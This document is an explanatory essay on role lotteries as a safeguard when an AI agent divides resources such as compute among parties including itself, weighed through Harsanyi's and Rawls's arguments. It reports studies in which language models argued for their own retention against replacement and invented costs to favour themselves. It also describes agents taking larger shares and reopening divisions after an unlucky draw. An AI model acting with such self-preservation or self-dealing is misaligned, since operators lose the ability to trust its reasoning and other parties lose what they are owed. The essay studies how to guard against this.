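# Random role assignment after an AI agent fixes an allocation rule

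## What the design is and what it is meant to prevent

Random role assignment is a safeguard for when an AI agent divides something of value among several parties and is itself one of them. The agent first commits to the share of resources that each position, or role, will receive. A role lottery then decides which party takes which role. The agent stays in charge of the division, which it may understand better than anyone else, but loses its reason to divide the resources in its own favour.

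Suppose an agent has 100 hours of computing time to divide between its own job and another agent's. Any hour that one job uses is unavailable to the other. *R³-Bench* (2026), which tests language models working under shared budgets, treats this trade-off as a reasoning problem in its own right. The agent takes 70 hours and leaves 30. When its operator asks why, it replies that its job is harder, that it has already loaded its data, and that the other job could run on a smaller model. All of this may be true, but the operator cannot easily tell whether the agent is describing the two jobs accurately or settled on 70 hours first and then put together a case for it.

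Language models selectively produce reasons that favor their own role. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested 23 models on the same software-upgrade decisions twice, once as the deployed system facing replacement and once as the proposed replacement. Most models argued for themselves both times in more than 40% of the scenarios. Biased models often cited switching costs and operational risks that were not in the scenario when they were the deployed system, but dismissed the same costs as negligible when they were the replacement.

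### Why self-favouring is hard to measure

Judging whether the agent took too much requires a neutral reference allocation, which is the division an unbiased chooser would have made. There is no agreed way to find this division. Han, Hosseini and colleagues count the sharing of compute among the standard problems of fair division, and they point out in *Fair Like Us?* (2026) that no single formal definition of fairness can always be satisfied.

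Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, give an example in which recipients A and B divide three goods. A values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and B values them at 35, 40 and 25. An equal division gives each recipient 35 and leaves one good unused. The division that is best for the worse-off recipient gives A 45 and B 65. The division with the largest total gives A 80 and B 40. Suppose A chooses the division and takes the 80. A has favoured itself by 45 points if the equal division was the right one, by 35 if the right one was the division that is best for the worse-off recipient, and not at all if it was the division with the largest total.

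A disinterested judge cannot always settle whether a model is favoring itself. Migliarini and colleagues also gave models the upgrade decision as outside evaluators of two third-party systems. When the replacement was only slightly better, the neutral evaluator frequently kept the old system too, which is reasonable because switching has costs and the scenario set no threshold for upgrading. A deployed model that argues for its own retention in that range may therefore give the same answer as the neutral evaluator, even though the models' self-serving reversals were most common there.

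One can sometimes build a reference by measurement. *R³-Bench* used separate runs on single problems to work out how a model would have done under an equal split of the budget and under a split fitted to its measured performance. With moderate budget pressure and no tools, the equal split beat the model's own division for three of six models, so it is a useful yardstick but not a universal one. This method works because all the problems count towards one result. When the jobs belong to different parties, someone still has to decide how much each party's success counts.

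The role lottery does without the reference. The legal scholar Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, uses the term "veil rule" for any rule that suppresses self-interested decisions by leaving the decision-maker uncertain about who will gain. He grants that theorists dispute what an undistorted decision would look like, and argues that working institutions need not resolve the dispute, because they only aim to stop the crude self-dealing that every plausible standard condemns. A role lottery acts on the agent's incentives before it chooses, so nobody has to compare the result with a correct answer afterwards. (Nor does the lottery certify that the result is fair.)

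An operator could instead have someone with no stake in the outcome divide the hours. Vermeule classes that remedy with conflict-of-interest rules, which make the decision-maker certain that it will not benefit. But an outsider may know much less about the two jobs, and operators often let the agent divide the hours because it knows the jobs.

### The protocol

The design has four steps, in this order:

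1. Define the roles. List the positions in the division and the tasks that go with each.
2. Commit to the allocation rule. The agent states what each role receives, in a form that it cannot change later.
3. Draw. A random device outside the agent's control assigns the parties to the roles with equal odds.
4. Carry out the result. Each party receives the share, and takes on the tasks, of the role it drew.

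Swapping any two steps breaks the design. If the draw comes before the commitment, the agent knows its role when it writes the rule, so "70 hours for role 1" means "70 hours for me" if it drew role 1. Drawing before the roles are defined has the same effect, because the agent knows which label it holds and can define that role generously.

Committing to an allocation before defining the roles does less damage, because the agent still does not know which role it will get, but the commitment binds it to very little. A promise of 60 hours to role 1 and 40 to role 2 favors role 1 if the roles carry equal work, but favors role 2 if role 1 carries four-fifths of the work, so whoever later writes the task lists decides the real division.

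If the parties start using computing hours before the draw, the draw comes too late, because they can't return hours that a job has already used. Any use before there is a rule, or before roles are assigned, is at the agent's discretion, and the agent can write a rule afterwards to fit it.

The agent must not learn the result of the draw until it has committed to a rule, but the draw itself can happen earlier. A result drawn last week and kept in a sealed envelope would work just as well, provided that nothing leaks.

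The rule also has to remain binding after the draw. Vermeule observes that later decision-makers often overturn durable rules, or read them narrowly, once they know whom the rules hurt, and that the people who make the rules can anticipate this. Similarly, an agent that expects to reopen the division after an unlucky draw, say by charging "overhead" to the other party's share, has no reason to moderate the rule in the first place.

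### What equal odds change

Suppose there are n roles, role i receives xᵢ, and u(x) is the agent's utility from receiving x, meaning how much x is worth to it. An agent that knows it holds role k gets u(xₖ), and if it is selfish it makes xₖ as large as it can. Before a draw with equal odds, its expected utility is

EU = (1/n) × [u(x₁) + u(x₂) + … + u(xₙ)]

Relabelling the roles only reorders the terms in the agent's expected-value sum, so the total does not change. A rule that gives 70 hours to role 1 and 30 to role 2 is worth as much to the agent as the reverse. The agent therefore has no motive to favour one role as its own. This holds only if the agent is equally likely to get each role. If it had a 90% chance of getting role 1, that role's term would have nine times the weight of role 2's, and the agent would again have a motive to favour role 1.

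The formula does not require equal shares. Suppose each of the two jobs needs 60 hours to finish and is worthless unfinished. A 50/50 rule finishes neither job. A 70/30 rule finishes one, which gives the agent an even chance of success before the draw, so a purely selfish agent will commit to the unequal rule. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls took different sides in an old dispute about how a chooser in this position should weigh the roles. Harsanyi took their average, while Rawls looked to the worst of them (the maximin rule).

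Economists usually study choices of this kind with the dictator game, which *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) traces to work by Kahneman and colleagues in 1986. One player, the dictator, splits a sum of money between herself and a recipient. The recipient cannot respond, unlike in the ultimatum game, where the second player can reject the offer. A dictator who cares only about her own money therefore gives nothing, so any gift suggests another motive. Experimenters can also make giving wasteful. In one prompt from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the other player receives only a quarter of each dollar the model gives up.

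A wasteful game of this sort will serve as a running example. Role 1 starts with all 12 units. The allocation rule is a number t between 0 and 12. Role 1 gives up t units, and half of them are lost in the transfer to role 2, so role 1 ends up with 12 − t and role 2 with t/2. At t = 4, the shares are 8 and 2. At t = 8, both roles get 4, and a third of the original units are lost.

A selfish agent that knows it holds role 1 sets t = 0 and keeps all 12. If it knows it holds role 2, it sets t = 12, which gives it 6 and destroys the other 6. Under a role lottery, it chooses t before learning its role, so its expected utility, ½u(12 − t) + ½u(t/2), depends on the payoffs of both roles.

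### A real draw over whole roles

Rawls's veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which the chooser imagines not knowing which position in society will be hers. Vermeule notes that decision-makers in actual institutions usually know their own identities and interests, so a real rule has to create the uncertainty some other way. He regards random selection as the most direct way, though American constitutional law hardly uses it.

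The difference between an imagined veil and a real lottery matters for AI agents because an imagined veil is easy to put in a prompt. The prompt can tell the agent to divide the 12 units as if it did not know its role, but an agent that holds role 1 still receives 12 − t. It may comply because it follows instructions, but its payoff gives it no reason to. A real lottery changes the agent's payoff because its role is drawn only after it fixes the rule.

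Experimental economists also use a procedure that resembles a role lottery but lacks its incentive. Every participant chooses as if she were the dictator, and a later draw decides who gets that role. A participant's choice takes effect only if she is drawn as the dictator, so a selfish participant still keeps everything. People respond to the uncertainty anyway. In *The role of role uncertainty in modified dictator games*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel found that the most common choices under role uncertainty, at 64%, were those that increased the total payoff at a cost to the dictator. Without role uncertainty, selfish choices were the most common, at 69%. So when behaviour changes under a draw, the change in incentives may not be the cause.

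Even a genuinely random draw can fail its purpose if it covers only the shares. For example, if the rule gives each role 50 hours but the agent has assigned itself the lighter workload by name, the draw is between two identical shares and the agent keeps its advantage. The draw therefore has to assign whole roles, including their tasks, and xᵢ in the formula has to represent everything that comes with role i. In the 12-unit game, the roles have no tasks, so xᵢ is just the share.

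### What an AI agent can have at stake

The design assumes that the agent's choices respond to which role it will hold. Unlike a person in a laboratory experiment, an AI agent doesn't take home the money its role earns. If the payoff has no influence on its choices, assigning roles at random won't change the rule it picks.

The easiest stake to set up is a payoff assigned in the instructions, such as one point per unit. Whether points influence a model's choices seems to depend on the model and the setting. Assigned values did work as a stake when Han and colleagues gave models private values for items of treasure and offered them swaps. The models essentially never accepted a swap that helped another party but left the model itself worse off, though people sometimes did.

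*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), by contrast, had models choose between a local action and a query that benefited the group but could lower their own payoff. All five models tested on this identified the action with the higher payoff for themselves at least 99.7% of the time. Yet when the query lowered their own assigned payoff, Fable still made it in 97.9% of cases and Opus in 46.3%. In that setting, a lottery over points would prevent little self-serving behavior by Fable.

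Even where points influence an agent, they may not behave like utilities. In theory, multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number should leave behaviour unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that five commercial models cooperated at substantially different rates when only the scale changed, although one model, Grok, largely drove the shared effect. The symmetry between roles still holds for any u, as long as the same u applies to every role, but one cannot infer from the points which division the agent will choose.

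In the compute case, the agent's stake is more likely to be success at its task. The lottery then influences the agent only if its share of hours determines whether its job gets done. If 30 hours would finish either job, the agent loses nothing by drawing the smaller share. If the operator scores both agents on their joint result, the agent has little reason to favour its own job, so there is little bias for the lottery to correct.

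An agent may also act for someone else. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), each model represents one of three constituencies and is instructed to maximise that constituency's payoff, and one of the models makes the only final offer. Such an agent could be indifferent to its own computing time but strongly prefer that its client get more. The draw then has to decide what the client receives. If it shuffled the agents but each client kept the same entitlement, the agent would still have a motive to favour its client.

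Before relying on a lottery, an operator can test whether the agent has a stake in its role by giving it the 12-unit game once in role 1 and once in role 2 and seeing whether its choice of t moves in its own favour. If it does, the role matters to the agent's choices. If it does not, the result is harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its verdict in only 3.5% of Migliarini and colleagues' upgrade scenarios, the lowest rate of any model they tested. But when they used real benchmark results, it consented to replacement by nearly any challenger, including some with weaker published scores. A low reversal rate can come from weighing the evidence or from deference, and an agent that defers to everyone may divide badly for reasons that a role lottery does not address.

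## Harsanyi's view: an equal chance of every role makes self-interest impartial

An agent that cares which role it gets, and has an equal chance of each, must weigh the good roles against the bad ones before it commits to a rule. Harsanyi proposed judging each rule by how well someone would do on average across the roles. He thought a self-interested person who chose this way would be making a moral judgement, because equal odds would leave her no position to favour as her own.

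The economist William Vickrey had the idea first. In a paragraph published in 1945, he imagined a person who must choose which of several economies to join, knowing the incomes in each and having an equal chance of taking any member's place. Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, gave much the same argument in two pages without symbols. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, restated it with an addition about tastes that matters a good deal for a real lottery. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, credit Harsanyi's two papers with opening the way to a theory of social welfare under uncertainty.

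### From equal odds to the highest average

Harsanyi's later essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977) illustrates the argument with a millionaire who prefers capitalism to socialism because capitalism made him a millionaire, while socialism would make him at best a badly paid official. His preference may be perfectly reasonable, but nobody would call it a moral judgement. Harsanyi then has the chooser compare the two systems without knowing which position he would hold in either. The argument runs as follows:

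1. A judgement about a social system is impartial if the person making it does not know which position in the system will be hers.
2. She treats this ignorance as an equal chance of each position. With n positions, each has a probability of 1/n.
3. A rational person who faces given odds picks the option with the highest expected utility. (John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived this rule in the 1940s from a few conditions on consistent preferences.)
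4. If U₁ is the utility of whoever holds position 1, and so on, her expected utility is (1/n) × [U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ]. That is the average utility of the society's members, so she picks the system in which the average is highest.

This is a form of utilitarianism, and for a fixed number of people it ranks systems in the same order as total utility. None of the four steps gives special weight to the worst position. Neuman (2026) likewise observes in *Justice After Identity*, a study of language models' moral judgements, that hiding people's identities from the models does not by itself establish priority for the worst off.

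Critics have mostly attacked the move from ignorance to equal odds. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, points out that it relies on a much-criticised principle, usually credited to Laplace, that someone with no information should treat all possibilities as equally likely. One can accept that an impartial judge doesn't know her position and still deny that she should assign each of the n positions a probability of 1/n. Rawls rejected any use of probabilities here.

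This objection doesn't apply to a real role lottery, because the odds are a physical fact about the random device. The agent can be told the odds and, ideally, verify them. The third step can still be disputed. Harsanyi thought that any rule other than expected utility, and Rawls's maximin rule in particular, was irrational.

Harsanyi thought that a person who knows her position can still make a moral judgement if she does her best to disregard it. He distinguished her personal preferences, which give extra weight to herself and her friends, from her moral preferences, which guide her when she forces herself to be impartial. A role lottery works with personal preferences alone, so the agent doesn't have to force itself to be impartial.

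The 12-unit game shows where the average leads. Role 1 gives up t units and role 2 receives half of them. Suppose the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it values a gamble at its average payoff, so that u(x) = x. Before the draw it expects

½(12 − t) + ½(t/2) = 6 − t/4

Each unit that role 1 gives up lowers the agent's expected payoff by a quarter of a unit. The agent therefore sets t = 0 and commits to the division (12, 0), which gives it an expected payoff of 6 units. The division (8, 2) would give it 5, and (4, 4) would give it 4.

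A selfish agent that knew it held role 1 would write the same rule. The lottery still removes the reason an agent in role 2 would have for setting t = 12. But an operator who sees only the committed rule cannot tell whether the agent averaged over both roles or knew it would get the better one.

If the transfer lost nothing, the lottery would remove a risk-neutral agent's motive for giving itself more, but would not give it a motive to share. The agent would expect 6 units at every value of t, so it would be indifferent between (12, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 12). The same is true of the 100 hours of computing time if every hour is worth the same to both jobs, because 50/50 and 100/0 splits both give the agent an expected 50 hours.

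Harsanyi averaged utilities rather than units, so he was not committed to (12, 0) for people. Hare notes in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism* that extra money is worth less to someone who already has plenty, so moves towards equality tend to raise total utility. Whether the same holds for an AI agent depends on what the units do for it and on its attitude to risk.

### Whose tastes go into the average

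In Harsanyi's formula, U₂ is what position 2 is worth to the person who occupies it. Harsanyi specified in a footnote to his 1955 paper that the observer must have an equal chance of being put in the place of any member of society, taking on that member's attitudes and tastes as well as her income. If position 2 belongs to a devout vegetarian, a free steak adds nothing to U₂, however much the observer likes steak.

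Vickrey's chooser doesn't know her income but keeps her own tastes. Mongin shows that this version yields a utilitarian formula only if everyone has the same preferences over gambles, in which case it hardly matters whose tastes the chooser uses. He also doubts that it is impartial enough to support a moral judgement. Someone who assesses every position by her own preferences is still judging from her own point of view, even if she doesn't know which position she will get. Hare reaches the same condition as Harsanyi by a different route. He says that I should do for others what I would wish done for me if I had their likings, setting aside my present ones.

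An AI agent in a real role lottery is in the same position as Vickrey's chooser. The draw changes the agent's role but not its valuations, so it has the same u in every role.

Suppose agents A and B will each draw one of two roles, and A writes the rule. The budget covers one improvement. D1 adds memory to role 1, and D2 adds a search tool to role 2. A's work needs a lot of memory and little searching, while B's work is the other way round. On a common scale, the improvements have these values:

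| Improvement | Worth to A if A holds the role | Worth to B if B holds the role | What A expects before the draw | Expected benefit to whoever holds the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, for role 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| D2, for role 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

A has an even chance of holding role 1, so it expects ½ × 4 = 2 from D1 and ½ × 1 = 0.5 from D2, and it picks D1. Yet whoever ends up with the improved role can expect to gain 3.5 from D2 and only 2.5 from D1. A has favoured itself without knowing or guessing which role it would get.

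The difference is easy to see in symbols. Write a(x) for what a role is worth to A and b(x) for what it is worth to B. A chooses the rule that maximises

½ × [a(x₁) + a(x₂)]

Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being either agent in either role, so there are four cases, and she maximises

¼ × [a(x₁) + a(x₂) + b(x₁) + b(x₂)]

She expects 1.25 from D1 and 1.75 from D2, so she picks D2. Her sum includes B's valuations, which A's sum leaves out. The two sums always favour the same rule if a and b are the same function, as they are when both agents value units of a single resource in the same way. This is true of the 12-unit game if both parties are risk-neutral. The more the roles differ in kind, with memory in one and tools or deadlines in another, the more freedom A has to fill them with things that only A wants. A has the most freedom to do this if it also writes the role definitions.

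An operator could tell A to take on B's tastes when considering the roles B might hold. This brings back the imagined veil, at least in part, because the draw gives A no reason to take B's tastes seriously. A might also misjudge them in good faith. Harsanyi warns against using our own dislike of seafood to judge how much a devoted fish eater enjoys fish, and he concedes that our estimates of other people's utilities can be quite wrong when we know little about them. If A asks B instead, B has a reason to overstate how much it values the search tool.

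Harsanyi believed that observers who knew enough psychology would all compare people's positions in the same way, but Mongin denies this. In one of his examples, a Londoner would like to live in Paris with a Parisian's love of culture, while the Parisian would like to live in London with a Londoner's taste for success. Even if each understands the other's life perfectly, they rank the two lives differently. On Mongin's account, Harsanyi's premises imply that each observer averages utilities by her own formula. Two AI agents that sincerely tried to be Harsanyi's observer could therefore commit to different rules, however well informed they were.

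### Equal chances and equal results

Harsanyi's observer cares about her total chance of a good result. The economist Peter Diamond (1967) objected that this leaves out something that matters to a fair-minded person. He was responding to a companion theorem in Harsanyi's 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. That theorem arrives at a weighted sum of utilities without a veil, but the objection also applies to the impartial observer.

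*Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2010) restates Diamond's example for an observer who has an even chance of being either of two people. Only one of them can have a good, and having it is worth 1 while going without is worth 0. A planner can give the good to the first person outright or toss a coin for it. If the planner gives it to the first person, the observer has a half chance of being that person, so her expected utility is 0.5. If the planner tosses a coin, she has a half chance of winning whichever person she is, so her expected utility is again 0.5. She is therefore indifferent, but Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives each person a "fair shake".

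People who share Diamond's view are judging ex ante fairness, which concerns people's chances before the draw, rather than ex post fairness, which concerns what they hold afterwards. The coin improves only the chances, since one person ends up with the good and the other without it either way. This makes the objection awkward for standard theory. *Fairness and risk attitudes*, a recent philosophical paper, explains that accepting Diamond's view means giving up state dominance, the principle that one option cannot be better than another if its result is no better however chance turns out. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the result is no better than if the good had been given to one person without a toss, yet tossing the coin seems fairer.

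Harsanyi replied in 1975 that the coin toss is superfluous because, as Grant and colleagues report his argument, "the great lottery of (pre-)life" has already given each child an equal chance of being each individual. He also doubted that randomising makes an allocation fairer.

This reply limits how far Harsanyi's view can justify a role lottery. If an imagined lottery over identities is as good as a real one, then an agent that takes all 12 units has treated the other party as fairly as an agent that draws lots for the units. On Harsanyi's premises, the real draw matters only because it affects the rule the agent writes beforehand. Someone who also thinks the draw is fair to the losing party needs Diamond's view, or something like it.

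Grant and colleagues locate the disagreement precisely. Their observer faces lotteries of two kinds: an imaginary one over which person she will be, which they call an accident of birth, and real ones over what happens to people, which they call life chances. Harsanyi assumed that she treats the two alike. Grant and colleagues drop that assumption. They still require the observer to accept each person's own preferences about the risks that person faces, and each person still follows expected utility. The observer follows its key consistency condition only for the lottery over identities. As long as people disagree enough about which outcomes they prefer, she must then rank policies, at equal odds, by

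(1/n) × [φ₁(U₁) + φ₂(U₂) + … + φₙ(Uₙ)]

where Uᵢ is person i's expected utility from the real lottery and each φᵢ is some increasing function. If the observer is indifferent between accidents of birth and life chances, every φᵢ is a straight line and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's average. If she prefers life chances, every φᵢ is concave, which means that it rises more and more slowly. She then dislikes inequality in people's prospects.

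Take the square root as φ for both people in Diamond's case. Handing the good to one of them scores ½√1 + ½√0 = 0.5. Tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of 0.5 and scores √0.5, or about 0.71. The observer now prefers the coin. (The preference can also run the other way. Grant and colleagues describe a society whose members find real risk very uncomfortable, and an observer who would rather they knew their fates from birth.)

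In the 12-unit game, such an observer insists on more equal shares only when roles are fixed. If her φ is the square root and each unit is worth one unit of utility, she scores a division with fixed roles at ½√(12 − t) + ½√(t/2), which is highest at t = 4. She therefore picks (8, 2), which scores 2.12, over (12, 0), which scores 1.73. If a lottery assigns the roles, both parties expect 6 − t/4 under any rule, so her score is √(6 − t/4). That is highest at t = 0, so she switches to (12, 0), which now scores 2.45. She wanted role 1 to give something up because the two parties had unequal prospects, and the lottery has already made their prospects equal.

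A role lottery gives every party the same chance of every role, so every allocation rule passes the ex ante test. A concern for equal chances, which was meant to correct Harsanyi, therefore doesn't restrain the agent. The agent can commit to (12, 0) and, if the other party gets nothing, truthfully say that the draw was fair.

### When a fair draw excuses an unequal result

The philosopher John Broome's account of lotteries limits this excuse. In *Fairness* (1990), he argues that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is a reason for a person to have a good because it is owed to her, rather than because her having it would do the most good overall. When several people have equal claims to something that cannot be shared, the only way to satisfy the claims equally is to give it to no one, which is usually a waste. A lottery gives each of them an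 equal chance. Broome regards this chance as a partial or surrogate satisfaction of the claim, so the loser has received something, though less than she was owed.

Grant and colleagues list military service, kidney machines, school places and public housing among the things societies have allocated by lot. They also note that Broome later answered Diamond's puzzle by counting the means of allocation as part of the outcome. "Going without after a fair draw" and "going without because the planner chose someone else" then become different outcomes, and expected utility theory can rank one above the other.

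On Broome's account, a fair draw makes up for an unequal division only to the extent that the good could not be divided. The two jobs that each need 60 of the 100 hours are a good case for a draw, because an equal split would finish neither. If every hour helps both jobs equally, a draw does not justify a 100/0 rule, because the agent could have satisfied both claims in proportion without reducing the total benefit. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the 100/0 rule and an equal split here, and the lottery itself gives it no reason to choose the equal split, which is fairer.

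In the 12-unit game, the units can be divided equally only by destroying 4 of them. Broome thinks the overall good can outweigh fairness, so his account does not determine whether saving 4 units justifies leaving someone with none.

The excuse is stronger when the draw is repeated. Suppose the same two parties play 100 rounds with a fresh draw each time. Under (12, 0), each can expect 600 units, with a standard deviation of 60. Under (4, 4), each gets exactly 400. A given party has less than a one in a thousand chance of doing worse under (12, 0). Over many draws, equal chances lead to nearly equal results, and both parties benefit from the units that a transfer would have lost. This only works if the parties can carry units over between rounds. For example, a job that fails permanently without computing time in one round can't benefit from a lucky draw in the next.

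### Guaranteeing a minimum share

When a single draw has high stakes, an operator can limit the damage by guaranteeing every role a minimum share m. The agent may then commit to any rule that meets this minimum, and the role lottery is unchanged.

In the 12-unit game, role 2 gets t/2, so the agent must set t to at least 2m. A risk-neutral agent sets t to exactly 2m, which leaves role 1 with 12 − 2m and role 2 with m. The highest minimum that both roles can have is 4.

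| Guaranteed minimum | Division the agent commits to | Expected share of each party | Units lost in the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (12, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | (10, 1) | 5.5 | 1 |
| 2 | (8, 2) | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | (6, 3) | 4.5 | 3 |
| 4 | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

Each extra unit of the guarantee, m, narrows the gap between the roles by 3 units and lowers each party's expected payoff by half a unit. The operator has to fix m before the agent commits, because a risk-neutral agent that may choose m will set it to zero.

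The role lottery was attractive because nobody had to say what a fair division looks like, but now the operator has to choose m. Agreeing on a low minimum is much easier than agreeing on a full neutral reference allocation, because people who disagree about the right division may still agree that leaving one party with nothing is wrong. However, the table also shows that a risk-neutral agent always goes to the limit of what the minimum allows, so the operator's choice of m determines the division, even though the operator meant it as a safety net.

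It is also unclear what the minimum should be measured in. If an operator guarantees 45 hours to each of the two 60-hour jobs, neither can get more than 55, so neither finishes. A guarantee of 30 hours lets one job finish, but the other job's 30 hours are of no use to it. To set a sensible minimum, the operator needs to know what a given number of hours will do for each job, and it may have put the agent in charge because it lacked that knowledge.

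Setting the minimum at 4 in the 12-unit game gives the worse-off role as much as any rule can, but gives up a third of the units. An operator who does this has chosen Rawls's maximin rule for the agent instead of averaging over the roles.

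## Rawls's view: choose as if the worst role will be yours

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, argued that people behind a veil of ignorance would freely choose the arrangement whose worst position is best. He remarked that a person would make the same choice if her enemy were going to assign her place in society, but added that people behind the veil should not believe in any such enemy.

This maximin rule does not require equal shares. If a rule in the 12-unit game could give the two roles 9 and 5, it would beat (4, 4), because the worse role would get 5. Rawls has people start from an equal division and then accept inequalities that leave everyone better off, such as higher pay that covers the cost of training and encourages more productive work. The game has no such inequalities, since every other value of t leaves one role with less than 4.

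### Choosing without odds

In Rawls's thought experiment, the original position, people choose a conception of justice rather than divide a sum. They choose from a list of the main conceptions in social and political philosophy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own talents, aims or social position.

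Unlike an agent in a role lottery, the parties in Rawls's original position do not know any odds, and they cannot list the circumstances they might be in. Rawls has them disregard odds that rest only on Laplace's principle of treating unknown possibilities as equally likely, because their choice is too important to rest on such odds and they must be able to justify it to their descendants, who will live with the result.

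Harsanyi's observer takes on each person's tastes in turn. Rawls also objects that each utility in her sum therefore comes from a different set of preferences, so the total does not measure what the gamble is worth to anyone. He prefers to compare positions by "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, which he presumes any rational person wants whatever else she wants. Hours of computing time are a fair analogue, since almost any job can use them. Roles are harder to compare this way when they differ in kind, such as when one has memory and the other has a search tool.

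### When maximin is a sensible rule

Rawls concedes that maximin is a poor guide to most decisions under uncertainty. He illustrates it with a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars, to which the last column adds the averages:

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | 4.3 |
| D2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | 4.3 |
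| D3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6.3 |

Maximin selects D3, whose worst result is a gain of $500. Averaging also selects D3 if all three circumstances are equally likely. The two rules disagree only if circumstance 1 is fairly unlikely. If the other two circumstances are equally likely, D2 has the highest average when circumstance 1 has a probability below about 21%. Someone who cannot tell whether that probability is 5% or 50% therefore cannot tell which decision has the best average.

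Rawls considers maximin reasonable under three conditions, the first being that the chooser doesn't know the odds. The second is that she cares very little about gains above the minimum she can secure. In the table, that would mean $500 covers her needs and the further $900 she might win from D2 hardly matters. The third is that the other options could have results she can hardly accept, as a loss of $800 might be for someone with no savings.

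Rawls thinks the original position meets all three conditions to a very high degree. His own principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum by securing equal basic liberties and then arranging inequalities to benefit the worst off. With a utilitarian principle, people would risk living under institutions they could not tolerate. He mentions the claim that utilitarianism could justify serfdom, or even slavery, if the benefits to others were large enough.

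A role lottery with stated odds fails the condition about ignorance. Whether it meets the other two depends on what the agent needs the units for. If a job needs 4 units and can't use more, gains above 4 are worthless. If a job that gets nothing this week can run next week, drawing the worse role is a nuisance but hardly intolerable.

### Promises that the loser can keep

Rawls also argues from "the strains of commitment", the difficulty of keeping the agreement after the veil lifts. The parties choose only once, and each must be able to honour the agreement even if she ends up in the worst position. Someone who gambled her liberties on the average principle and lost would remember that she had turned down a safe alternative. Rawls doubts that people could keep such an agreement, and therefore that they could make it in good faith.

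The last step of the role lottery puts a similar strain on the agent. If it committed to (12, 0) and then drew role 2, it would have to stand by while the other party used all 12 units. The operator can enforce the shares with a scheduler that cuts off access, but it's harder to enforce good work on the losing role's tasks. A (4, 4) rule puts less strain on the agent because neither role loses. But Rawls accepts that the argument no longer applies when every option carries a similar risk. With the two 60-hour jobs, at least one must fail under any rule, including one chosen by maximin.

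In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguishes between maximin as a standard for judging how fairly a society distributes things and as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. He calls these "two very different things" and aims to defend the standard without relying on the rule. So someone can think maximin a foolish rule for gambling and still hold that institutions should put the worst off first. This distinction is also relevant to the common reading of maximin as infinite aversion to risk. In 1971, Rawls had already hidden the parties' risk attitudes from them so that his principles would not depend on anyone's taste for gambling.

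### Harsanyi's aeroplane and Rawls's answer

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argues that maximin bases a decision entirely on the worst possibility, however improbable it is. He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that she would have to fly to. Because the plane might crash and kill her, under maximin she should stay in New York, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, she could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

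Harsanyi also argues that no one can avoid probabilities by declining to state them. Suppose you are offered a choice between $100 if a certain candidate wins and $100 if she loses. It would be silly to refuse both bets, and whichever you take implies a view about whether her chances are above or below one half. In the same way, he argues, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst case were certain or nearly so, and nothing justifies so extreme an estimate. This objection is less damaging than the aeroplane example, because Rawls could grant that a cautious choice looks like a pessimistic forecast while denying that the chooser has made one. The aeroplane example doesn't rely on hidden forecasts, but the traveller in it has some idea of the odds, which the people in the original position lack.

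Harsanyi also rejects maximin as a moral standard. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully. The other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. On Harsanyi's reading, Rawls's principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, while utilitarianism and common sense favor the otherwise healthy patient, who would benefit more.

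Harsanyi wrote his paper in May 1973, and Rawls answered him in print before it appeared. In that 1974 article, which Harsanyi quotes, Rawls said maximin was "a macro not a micro principle" and was not meant for questions such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi added a postscript calling this defence "singularly inept". He argued that the example of two patients could be replaced with one of a health service deciding which of several hundred thousand patients get priority. He also asked how many people must be involved before a different principle applies, if moral principles change with scale.

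*A Theory of Justice* offers a better distinction than one based on the number of people. Rawls was writing about the basic structure of society, the institutions that determine what people produce, what they may claim and how their lives are likely to go. He distinguished this from "allocative" justice, which concerns dividing a given stock of goods among particular people whose needs are known and who did not produce the goods together. For allocative problems, he thought it natural to divide according to need, or even to maximise total satisfaction. Harsanyi's health service is large, but it is also part of a society's institutions, so this distinction does not fully answer his example.

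### Which side an agent's allocations fall on

Dividing 100 hours of computing time between two jobs looks like an allocative problem, because the hours are fixed in number, neither agent produced them, and each job's needs are roughly known.

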